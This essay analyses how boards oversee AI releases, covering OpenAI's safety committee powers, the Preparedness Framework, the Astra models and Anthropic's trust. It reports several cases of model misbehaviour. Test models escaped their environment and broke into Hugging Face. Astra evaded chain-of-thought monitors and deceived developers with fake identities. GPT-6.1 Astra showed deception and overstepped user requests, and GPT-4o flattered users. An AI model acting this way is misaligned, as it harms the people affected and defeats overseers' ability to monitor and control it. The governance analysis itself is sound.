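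Directors may also lack the knowledge to judge a model. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its launch, reported in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that OpenAI's board had not tried the model before its early release and did not know how easily users could get around its restrictions. A board can also lose expertise when its members change. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have the same kind of safety experience as their predecessors, according to Piedmont Exedra.

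Specialists also have trouble judging whether a model is safe. In her deposition, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, and said the joint safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" (Lopatto, 2026). If no test can settle the question, even expert directors would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

Directors can check some things without technical training. When Microsoft's lawyer suggested that Schizer knew nothing about AI, he replied that he did not need to know about it to assess a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Any careful director can ask whether the required tests took place, who disagreed with the conclusion and whether the safeguards described in the report are already working. Asking those questions would have exposed the false report about the GPT-4 enhancements. The board needs expert members or its own advisers to find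 a dangerous ability that the testers missed.

The objection that the board would approve everything is the hardest to assess. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. But the joint board had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements when Altman said it had approved them all, so approval was apparently not automatic.

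A long run of approvals is weak evidence of whether a board reviews proposals carefully. Suppose that 5% of the models that reach a board are unsafe, and that it rejects 60% of those and none of the safe ones. It then rejects 3% of all proposals, and the chance that it approves ten in a row is 0.97 to the power of 10, or about 74%. A board that approved everything without reading the proposals would always approve ten in a row, so ten approvals do little to distinguish it from the first board. A more informative measure would be how often managers added safeguards or postponed a launch because they expected the directors to object. A record of votes alone would not show this, but drafts of the proposals and the directors' questions might.

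## What can a board do with a right to delay or halt a release?

A right to delay a release lets a board hold a model back while staff run more tests or add safeguards, and a right to halt lets it hold the model back for good. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has both powers. Its chair has testified that it formally requested a delay twice, but there is no public case of it stopping a release against management's wishes.

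### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is useful only if the board might learn something or the company might fix something in the meantime. In an invented example, 5% of proposed releases are unsafe, and two more weeks of testing would expose 60% of those without wrongly flagging any safe model. Delaying every release by two weeks would prevent an unsafe one in 3% of cases. The delay is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about 33 times as much harm as a two-week wait. If the extra tests would expose only 10% of unsafe models, an unsafe release has to do more than 200 times as much harm as the wait.

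A board can halt a release without new evidence, but the directors have to be confident enough to give up everything the model would have been worth. Many will find it easier to vote for a two-week delay for more tests, even if they doubt that the tests will settle much. If the board keeps voting for short delays, it can end up halting the release without ever having voted to do so.

A power to require safeguards gives directors an option between approving a release unchanged and delaying or halting it. For example, they could allow a launch on the condition that the company restricts the model's hacking abilities to vetted users. Most customers would still get the model on time.

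### From advice to authority

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and it had none of these powers. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

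The people whose launches the committee would discuss therefore helped write its advice. They knew the models well, but the arrangement did little to separate proposing from approving, as Fama and Jensen expected a board to do.

The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. In September 2024, after that review, the board made the committee an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, and Altman left the committee.

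The committee now had the authority to delay a release. OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases and that it would get regular reports, including on models already in use. The committee would also approve a new framework with criteria for launches. Approving the criteria could matter as much as the right to delay, because it can affect every launch, even those the committee never examines. Before the announcement, the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of one model, o1.

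The committee was to oversee launches "along with the full board", which left unclear whether it could order a delay alone. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, assigns the authority to delay to the committee without mentioning the full board.

### The agreements with Delaware and California

Until October 2025, the committee's powers rested on a board resolution that the board could presumably have repealed. Those powers gained a firmer basis when OpenAI turned its for-profit business, which a nonprofit controlled, into a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and California's supervises charitable trusts, so both could have objected. They agreed not to in return for commitments about safety and control.

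The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms in paragraph 11 that the committee can already demand safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", and will keep this power. It can use this power even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Paragraph 9 requires the nonprofit and the PBC to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over "PBC actions relating to safety and security".

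Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings listed the same power to halt releases in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), which calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security.

The contract is useful because the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, while a separate corporation, the PBC, develops and releases the models. A board committee ordinarily acts for its own board, so without a contract the PBC's managers might argue that they did not have to obey the committee. The Foundation could still replace the PBC's directors, but that would be an awkward way to stop an imminent release.

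The agreements also replace the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors on safety and security issues. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on these issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers the committee's members, so they cannot treat lost revenue as a reason against delaying a release.

But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A manager who wanted to launch could argue that withholding a useful model harms that mission, or that the company needs the revenue to pursue the mission. The rule excludes profit as an end in itself, but directors will probably still hear many of the same arguments for launching.

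The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice of a change of control over the PBC but sets no period for a change to the committee's authority. It does not expressly let the attorney general refuse such a change, although he could argue in court that OpenAI had promised to preserve the power to halt releases. No clause specifically requires OpenAI to report when the committee uses that power.

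Observers disagreed about how much the new arrangement would achieve. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, thought the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen considered the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business. Both could have been right, because Bartlett was describing the committee's formal powers and Weissman was describing how the nonprofit had used its control.

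### Who sits on the committee

The committee probably has five members. It still had four in November 2025, when O'Brien interviewed Kolter. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he would join the Foundation's board and serve on the committee. Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were all still directors of the Foundation that month, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring.

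The chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards. If the committee does have five members, most of them also direct the company whose releases they can halt. D'Angelo also runs the website Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.

By late October 2026, the Foundation had to have a second director who served only on its own board. Christiano may be that director, since he did not mention a seat on the PBC's board. However, California's memorandum, unlike Delaware's version, calls for a "current" nonprofit director, which read literally means someone who was already on the board in 2025.

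Christiano described the committee's role as "overseeing risk management at OpenAI" and did not mention its power to stop releases. He said he hoped to provide expertise. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A member with these views might well ask for a delay, although he also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

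Christiano wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can hardly judge the committee that way because its proceedings are confidential, which is the reason Kolter gave O'Brien for not discussing past halts.

### Does a release have to wait for the committee?

OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution of September 15, 2024 that sets out the committee's powers. The public descriptions leave several basic points open.

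The committee can probably order a delay without the full board, because the later documents mention only the committee. No public document gives a voting rule. When the committee had four members, a two-two split would have defeated a motion to delay under Delaware's default rules. If it now has five and all attend, Kolter and Christiano need a third vote to order a delay, from a director who also sits on the PBC's board.

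OpenAI has not published a time limit either, or specified who decides when the company has addressed the safety concerns behind a delay. The committee is the natural judge, because a delay would barely constrain managers who could end it themselves. A halt has no stated end. The full board may also be able to end a delay or halt by replacing committee members who refuse to lift it, since boards normally choose the members of their committees.

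The most important unknown is whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. "Approval right" normally means it must wait. But the memorandum's wording covers every PBC action relating to safety and security, and a few part-time directors cannot approve every security patch and filter update. The word "effective" may therefore mean only that the committee can block anything it chooses to examine.

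The memorandum also describes the approval right as consistent with earlier practice. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, which OpenAI had described before the reorganisation as a power to delay. Calling the power an approval right may therefore not have changed the default.

Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 is better evidence because it describes what actually happened. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the committee had often asked for more data "prior to final review", and that this had delayed models. The requests would not have caused delays if managers could launch before the committee got its answer, so major releases probably do wait for its final review, as they would under an approval right. But this may be only a habit, which managers could abandon more easily than a contractual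 duty.

It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends beyond releases. It oversees "model development and deployment" and can require mitigation measures, so it could plausibly order the company to restrict internal use or pause a training run. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI how it interprets "safety and security", because the approval right depends on that phrase.

### The two formal requests

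Kolter also testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that nobody had objected when it used its authority. This partly answers Weissman, because the committee has sometimes changed when a model came out instead of approving every release immediately.

The testimony doesn't show how much the committee could achieve if managers resisted. Managers may have agreed because they knew the committee could insist, or because they had doubts of their own. Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee made the requests, and outsiders cannot tell whether the delays lasted two days or two months. Kolter testified in May 2026, so neither request can explain OpenAI's decisions on Astra later that year.

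Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, especially if it could hire staff. In September 2026, he and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, a model with this rating can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

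The decisions on Astra followed a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that other models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation, but the public does not know whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The main decisions of the next two months were as follows.

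| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Keeps many workloads paused until they meet the new rules |
| August 28 | Restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
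| September 28 | Confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI presented both the delays and the judgment that the safeguards were good enough as its own decisions. "We have delayed parts of Astra's development and release", it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). It did not mention the committee in its statement about either decision, or in the *Safety overview* (2026) that accompanied the launch, although two years earlier it had announced that the committee reviewed o1. The committee probably reviewed Astra too, since OpenAI had promised to brief it on major releases, but the three statements don't show what it asked for or whether it voted.

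Management was therefore willing to slow down without a public order from the committee, even under competitive pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the August pause came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

The pause worked much like a delay tied to a condition. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring, and held back certain larger runs until it had stricter requirements in place. The company set the condition and judged when it had been met. If the committee had ordered the same pause, directors outside management could have judged when OpenAI had met the condition.

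A committee could also consider test results that favoured a release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in tests of attempts to get round the model's refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

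OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company monitors for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A careful director might have asked for more work on monitoring before OpenAI released its most capable hacking model. Another might have accepted the risk because Astra respected its limits better in ordinary tests. The Critical threshold is based on what a model can do, so it cannot settle this disagreement. If a majority of the committee had wanted to wait, the committee could have used its power to halt a release that the thresholds permit.

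OpenAI also took a middle course by at first limiting access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The committee could have required this as a mitigation, but OpenAI announced it as part of its own plan.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also described the decision as OpenAI's.

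The company gave up more here than it had with the pauses in August, because it abandoned a launch that was only weeks away. But Jain spoke as a manager, and neither report attributes the decision to the committee. The directors may have asked for it in private, or managers may have expected them to object. Christiano had announced his appointment less than three weeks earlier, but the timing alone isn't evidence that he influenced the outcome. The simplest reading is that management made the decision and the committee at most agreed with it.

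In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but argued that a private company should not have to decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The committee only partly resolves this objection. Its members must put the mission before profit, but most also sit on the company's board, and the public cannot see how they vote.

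The GPT-6.1 decision also did not test whether the committee could block a release that managers wanted, because the managers themselves chose to stop. If the committee has ever opposed such a release, OpenAI has not said so publicly.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to disclose when and how the committee had required safeguards or held back a release. Even a short record would help if it showed when managers proposed each major release, when the committee finished its review, and any conditions it set. Outsiders could then see whether releases wait for the committee's review and whether managers ever go ahead without it. OpenAI could publish most of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

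## Can a board reverse a release decision after it has been made?

Since December 2023, OpenAI's directors have had a written right to reverse management's release decisions, but the company has not reported any use of it. The right works like a veto before a launch, but its effect afterward depends mainly on whether the model runs on the company's own servers.

### OpenAI's original decision process

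The first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted on December 18, 2023, set out four steps:

1. A group of staff called the Preparedness team tests the models and records their risks on a scorecard. It repeats the tests throughout training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubles. Each month it reports to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.
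2. The Safety Advisory Group assesses each case. Its chair sends the case to leadership with proposed next steps and the reasons for them, and shares it with the board.
3. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. It can decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice.
4. The board may review the decision and ask for more information. "Where necessary", it may reverse the decision or "mandate a revised course of action".

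OpenAI promised to send the advisory group's reports "concurrently" to leadership and the board, according to ETV Bharat. The directors would therefore read the group's reasoning themselves instead of waiting for executives to summarise it.

The fourth step lets the directors do more than undo a decision. They could leave a model available but order managers to restrict it to vetted users. The wording covers any decision, so in theory they could also release a model that management wanted to hold back. Changes to the framework went through the same process, so the board could reverse those too.

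The launch rule also gave directors a fairly definite standard for checking decisions, because OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. A director who doubted a decision could ask whether the test results supported that rating.

The process was weaker in an emergency. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask for a fast track, and the advisory group's chair would arrange an immediate response with leadership. The fast-track rule does not mention the board.

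It is also unclear who now carries out the first step. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the work has moved to several teams, the directors need to know which one is responsible for warning them.

### What changed in April 2025

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept the board's right of reversal in almost the same words but made it less prominent. The right appears only in an appendix on decision-making, and the introduction mentions only "oversight" by the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the final decisions to leadership and does not mention the board.

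Under the appendix, the committee can review decisions and demand information, while "the Board" can reverse them. Taken literally, this wording means the committee would have to go to the full board to undo a decision, although it can halt releases on its own.

The new version changed the board's information more than its powers.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate |
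| Who can reverse it | The board | The board |
| Who reviews decisions for the board | The board itself | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Regular reports | Monthly, from the Preparedness team | None specified |
| Documents on each case | The board receives them without asking | The committee has "visibility" and can demand reports |
| Who appoints the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, after consulting the board | Leadership |
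| Outside audits of test results | The board may request them | No specific right for the board |
| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The loss of the monthly reports probably matters more than the survival of the board's right to reverse a decision. Without that right, the directors could still use their general power to withdraw a model, but they could not easily replace a monthly report from the people who test the models. The briefings that OpenAI has promised the committee fill part of the gap, but they come from the leaders whose decision the committee may want to question.

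The new condition for release also leaves more to judgment. Directors could previously show that managers had broken the rule by pointing to a "high" rating. Now they have to argue that the safeguards do not reduce the risk enough, which is a harder argument to win against the company's own specialists.

These rules still applied in 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, referred readers to the same appendix for how it governs releases. In August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But when OpenAI applied the framework to Astra on September 1, it still linked to the April 2025 version. It does not appear to have published a third version since.

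A new version should at least specify which board it means. OpenAI wrote the current one before its reorganisation of October 2025, and the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation now each have a board. Most directors sit on both, so the ambiguity may make little difference in practice, but a manager trying to resist a reversal could use it to gain time.

### What a reversal can undo

If the directors reverse a release decision before the launch, nobody outside the company has used the model or depends on it, but the company still has it. When OpenAI's managers cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the company said it would use the same base model for future versions, as Jackson reported. Directors who thought a model was dangerous even inside the company would also have to restrict its internal use.

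The later the directors act, the less they can undo.

| Stage | What the company can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Decision made, model not yet launched | The planned release | The model itself, which staff can go on using or developing |
| Internal use | Access for staff and automated systems | Work the model has already done, and any damage it has caused outside |
| Selected users | Those users' access | What they have learned or built with the model |
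| General access through a service | Everyone's access, or only the latest update | Saved outputs, harm already done, and other models trained on the outputs |
| Downloadable weights | The company's own download page | Every copy that others have made |

OpenAI has shown that it can shut down an internal model completely. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI deactivated an unreleased, unnamed model that had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. The shutdown prevents that model from attacking anyone else, but it does not undo the break-in.

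Some of a model's abilities may also survive the withdrawal of a public service. Another developer can collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. If the first company then withdraws its model, the imitation keeps working and may have none of the original safeguards.

A board can do almost nothing to reverse a release once the model's weights are published. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight release indefinitely for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The release had already been delayed once and was due the following week. OpenAI published the weights in August, as the two gpt-oss models.

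Altman announced the delay as a management decision and did not mention the board. The directors could still have reversed the decision to publish in the weeks before the release, but not afterward. A company that gives its board only a right of reversal should therefore require a waiting period before it publishes any weights, because otherwise the weights may be public before the directors can act.

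### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's best-known withdrawal involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update, released on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter people excessively and encourage some users' anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI described the episode in two posts soon afterwards. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable.

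Managers decided both to launch the update and to withdraw it. Altman announced the rollback, and neither post mentions a vote by the board or its committee. Before the launch, the company's standard tests looked good and trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Management launched it anyway, and later called this a mistake.

A board with an approval right might well have approved the update on the same evidence. The testers' doubts were vague, the measurements were favourable, and this was one update among many. People learned more about the problem from a few days of ordinary use than from the tests.

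The update also probably fell outside the Preparedness Framework. The version OpenAI had published ten days earlier covers an update only if it could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, computer security or AI self-improvement. It no longer covers persuasion, which was the closest category in the 2023 version. The directors could have ordered a rollback under their general authority, but the framework gave staff no reason to report the update to them.

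OpenAI could roll back quickly because it still had an old version that worked. Reversal is harder with a new product, where customers may have nothing to go back to. The rollback also could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

### How many people a slow reversal affects

The harm from a bad release on a company's own servers depends partly on how long the release lasts. A simple measure of exposure is

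users per day × (days to notice + days to convene + days to withdraw).

In a hypothetical example, 10 million people use a new model each day. The company needs two days to notice a serious problem, the board needs three more to meet, and withdrawing the model takes one more. Over those six days, the exposure is 60 million user-days. If one user-day in a million leads to serious harm, about 60 people are seriously harmed before the model is withdrawn.

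| Arrangement | Users per day | Days to notice, convene and withdraw | Exposure in user-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board decides | 10 million | 2 + 3 + 1 | 60 million |
| Managers withdraw the model at once | 10 million | 2 + 0 + 1 | 30 million |
| The board decides, but nobody notices for 20 days | 10 million | 20 + 3 + 1 | 240 million |
| The board decides, after a launch to 1% of users | 100,000 | 10 + 3 + 1 | 1.4 million |

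Waiting for the board doubles the exposure in this example, but slow detection increases it far more. Limiting the launch to 1% of users helps most, even though it makes a rare problem harder to find. Serious cases fall from about ten a day with 10 million daily users to an average of one every ten days with 100,000, so the last row allows ten days to notice the problem.

OpenAI took about two days to recognise the GPT-4o problem, one to begin the rollback and one to complete it. If staff had waited three days for a board meeting before beginning the rollback, the episode would have lasted six days instead of four. OpenAI also reduced the harm by changing the model's instructions early, a step that needs no board vote.

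OpenAI now expects its monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity during some internal training and testing, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Few boards could assemble a quorum in that time, let alone understand the evidence.

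Staff should therefore be able to withdraw a model without the board's permission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which publicly describes the company's incident plan, already assigns containment to response teams and gives directors no role in it. The board's right to reverse a release matters when managers know about a problem and decide to leave the model running.

### When a reversal right is worth having

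A right of reversal does not delay safe releases. Managers can launch when they are ready, and directors need to meet only if something worries them. This suits routine updates, which may be too frequent for a board to examine one by one.

A right of reversal also lets directors use evidence that did not exist when managers made the decision. The UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra on September 28, 2026, 25 days after the model's release. According to Jackson, Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. A board that had voted before the launch would not have seen these results, but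 a right of reversal would let it reconsider the release in light of them.

The directors would need stronger evidence to withdraw a model than to stop its launch, because withdrawal loses more and prevents less harm. Suppose that an unsafe model would do 100 units of harm, and that giving up the release would lose 5 units of benefit. Stopping the launch is worthwhile if the model is more than 5% likely to be unsafe. Now suppose that the model is already in use and, if unsafe, has done 20 units of harm. Withdrawal would lose the same 5 units, plus another 5 from broken contracts and disruption to customers. It would prevent at most 80 units of harm, so the model must be more than 12.5% likely to be unsafe for withdrawal to be worthwhile. If the company has published the weights and withdrawal can prevent only 10 units of harm, withdrawal would only break even if the model were certain to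 be unsafe.

The money already spent on training and advertising should not affect this calculation, since the company cannot recover it either way. Directors may find it hard to ignore, particularly if they supported the launch and would now have to admit a mistake. But they should count the harm to customers, because the reversal would cause it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which nobody outside the company relied on, led some users to promise that they would switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson.

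A reversal after launch is also likely to cause a public quarrel if the executives still defend the model, because customers notice when a product disappears and will ask who was right. Before launch, a board can refuse a proposal in private, and managers can present the result as their own change of plan. OpenAI adopted its reversal rule only a month after the directors briefly dismissed Altman, so everyone involved knew how damaging an open conflict with the chief executive could be. Directors who expect such a conflict may wait for overwhelming evidence, and much of the harm will have happened by then.

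A company can make reversal easier by deciding before each launch what would lead it to withdraw the model, such as a confirmed attack that used the model or a safeguard that fails in ordinary use. Staff could then withdraw it at once, and managers would need the board's approval to restore it. The directors would no longer have to overrule the executives in public to take a dangerous model out of use.

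## What is a right to be notified worth?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, one of its directors at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that nobody had told the board beforehand and that the directors learned about it from Twitter. They would have known sooner if they'd had a right to be notified, but that right alone would not have let them stop the launch. Notice is useful when it gives people enough time and information to use another power they already have.

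### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI did not directly answer Toner's claim about Twitter. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, said he was disappointed that Toner was still revisiting these events and cited a law firm's review that had concluded the earlier directors did not dismiss Altman over product safety. Soon afterwards, Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. He described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and said managers had often discussed their release plans with the board. Both accounts could be true if the directors had heard about release plans in general but not about this product or its date.

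Altman's description also suggests that managers did not think the launch was important enough to need special notice. Developers had already been using GPT-3.5 models for months. ChatGPT gave the public a free and simple way to talk to one, and a million people signed up within five days. The board would have been entitled to notice of the launch under a rule covering every new public product, but perhaps not under one covering only new models.

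Murati testified in Musk's lawsuit about Altman's honesty over the safety review of a later model, so her testimony does not settle what the directors should have been told about ChatGPT. But the directors did give poor information as their reason for dismissing Altman in November 2023. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes their statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

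A week's notice would probably not have stopped the release of ChatGPT, since hardly anyone expected it to matter so much. But the notice would have let the directors ask how staff planned to watch for misuse, and what they would do if far more people used ChatGPT than they expected.

### What people can do with notice

Directors who hear about a release in advance can question managers, ask for more tests, or call a meeting and use their general power to stop the release. Notice combined with a mandatory waiting period therefore gives a board nearly as much control as a veto right, provided the directors are willing to use that power.

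An outside body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can advise managers or try to persuade directors, but it cannot give orders to the officers.

Anyone who receives notice can also threaten to resign or speak publicly. But a director who resigns loses access to information and leaves one fewer opponent of the release on the board. Directors and trustees usually have to keep a company's plans confidential, so a public warning may be too vague to persuade anyone. These threats work best in private, while managers can still change the plan without embarrassment.

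Notifying the board can help even if nobody objects. A manager who has to describe a launch and its test results in writing a week ahead may realize that a test is missing, or may finish the test because a director is likely to ask about it.

In the earlier example, a board with only a notification right stopped 24% of unsafe releases. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how quickly that figure falls when the notice is worse.

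| Kind of notice | Recipients can meet in time | They recognise the danger | They manage to stop the release | Unsafe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely notice to the board, with test results | 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |
| The same notice, sent the evening before | 20% | 60% | 50% | 6% |
| Timely notice without test results | 80% | 15% | 50% | 6% |
| Timely notice to people who can only advise | 80% | 60% | 10% | 4.8% |
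| Late notice without test results to people who can only advise | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.3% |

Because the three chances multiply, a company cannot make up for late notice by sending a longer report. In the second row, a report that let the directors recognise every danger would raise the share of unsafe releases stopped only from 6% to 10%. Sending the original report early enough would raise it to 24%.

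### The notice clauses in Anthropic's charter

The trust holds a special class of Anthropic's shares, Class T, which lets it elect most of the directors and gives it a right to advance notice. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, say that this right covers certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. They helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they are well placed to describe its terms, though not to judge them independently.

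According to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the charter as it stood in October 2026 required notice to the trust for actions such as transferring a majority of the company's shares or transferring a sufficiently capable model. The blogger presumes that notice is meant to let the trust act through its directors if it dislikes the plan, but does not say how capable the model must be or how many days' notice the trust gets.

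The time the trust has to intervene is public for share transfers. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examined the charter in 2024, reported that the trust must have five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sells or transfers stock carrying at least half of the votes. The clause, Article IV(D)(5)(b)(i)(3)(a), took effect that July. The author, who had no background in corporate law, thought a threshold of 2% might be better than 50% but was unsure how much it would burden the company.

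Five calendar days can include only two working days. This would happen if Anthropic sent the notice on a Thursday evening before a public holiday on Monday, because the period would end on Tuesday evening. In that time, the trustees would have to read the documents, agree on a response and speak to the directors, who would then need to hold a board meeting. Five days might be enough for a share sale, where the main question is who will gain control, but it would be much too short for new safety tests on a model.

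The model clause also probably doesn't cover an ordinary launch. "Transfer" most naturally means handing the model itself to somebody else, for example by selling the weights to another company. Publishing the weights might count too, since anyone could then have a copy. But on this reading, Anthropic could open its most capable model to millions of users through its own service without triggering the clause.

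A clause limited to transfers still covers the decisions that are hardest to reverse. The trustees could object before another company received the weights. If the charter gives them only five days for transfers too, they would need to know the test results before those days began.

These clauses may have changed since then. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before selling shares to the public. That sale has probably happened, because Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, reported selling Class A shares on November 27 (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*).

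### Can the trust block a release?

Anthropic's trust can block important decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). loops mentions only a right to be notified. The difference matters a great deal for releases, because a body that can block a launch does not need to persuade anyone else to stop it.

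Anthropic's own descriptions support the narrower reading. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed four days after the German article appeared, says that the trust can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, and that Class T stock "does not otherwise have voting rights with respect to matters submitted to stockholders generally". A veto over releases is still possible, because companies do not normally submit releases to stockholders, and a separate clause could require the trust's consent. But Morley and colleagues describe only two powers attached to the shares, electing directors and receiving notice. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described the trust's role as choosing directors and advising the board and the company's leaders.

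The trust therefore almost certainly has no general veto over releases. The Journal's claim could still be correct in a looser sense, because the trust can block some decisions in other ways:

- It can refuse to approve a risk report that relies on marginal risk, though this does not directly stop a release.
- It can refuse to let the company convert its Class T shares into ordinary ones, which, according to loops, requires the trust's consent. This protects the trust's own position.
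- It can ask the directors it elected to vote against a plan. The directors then make the decision, and they may disagree with the trustees.

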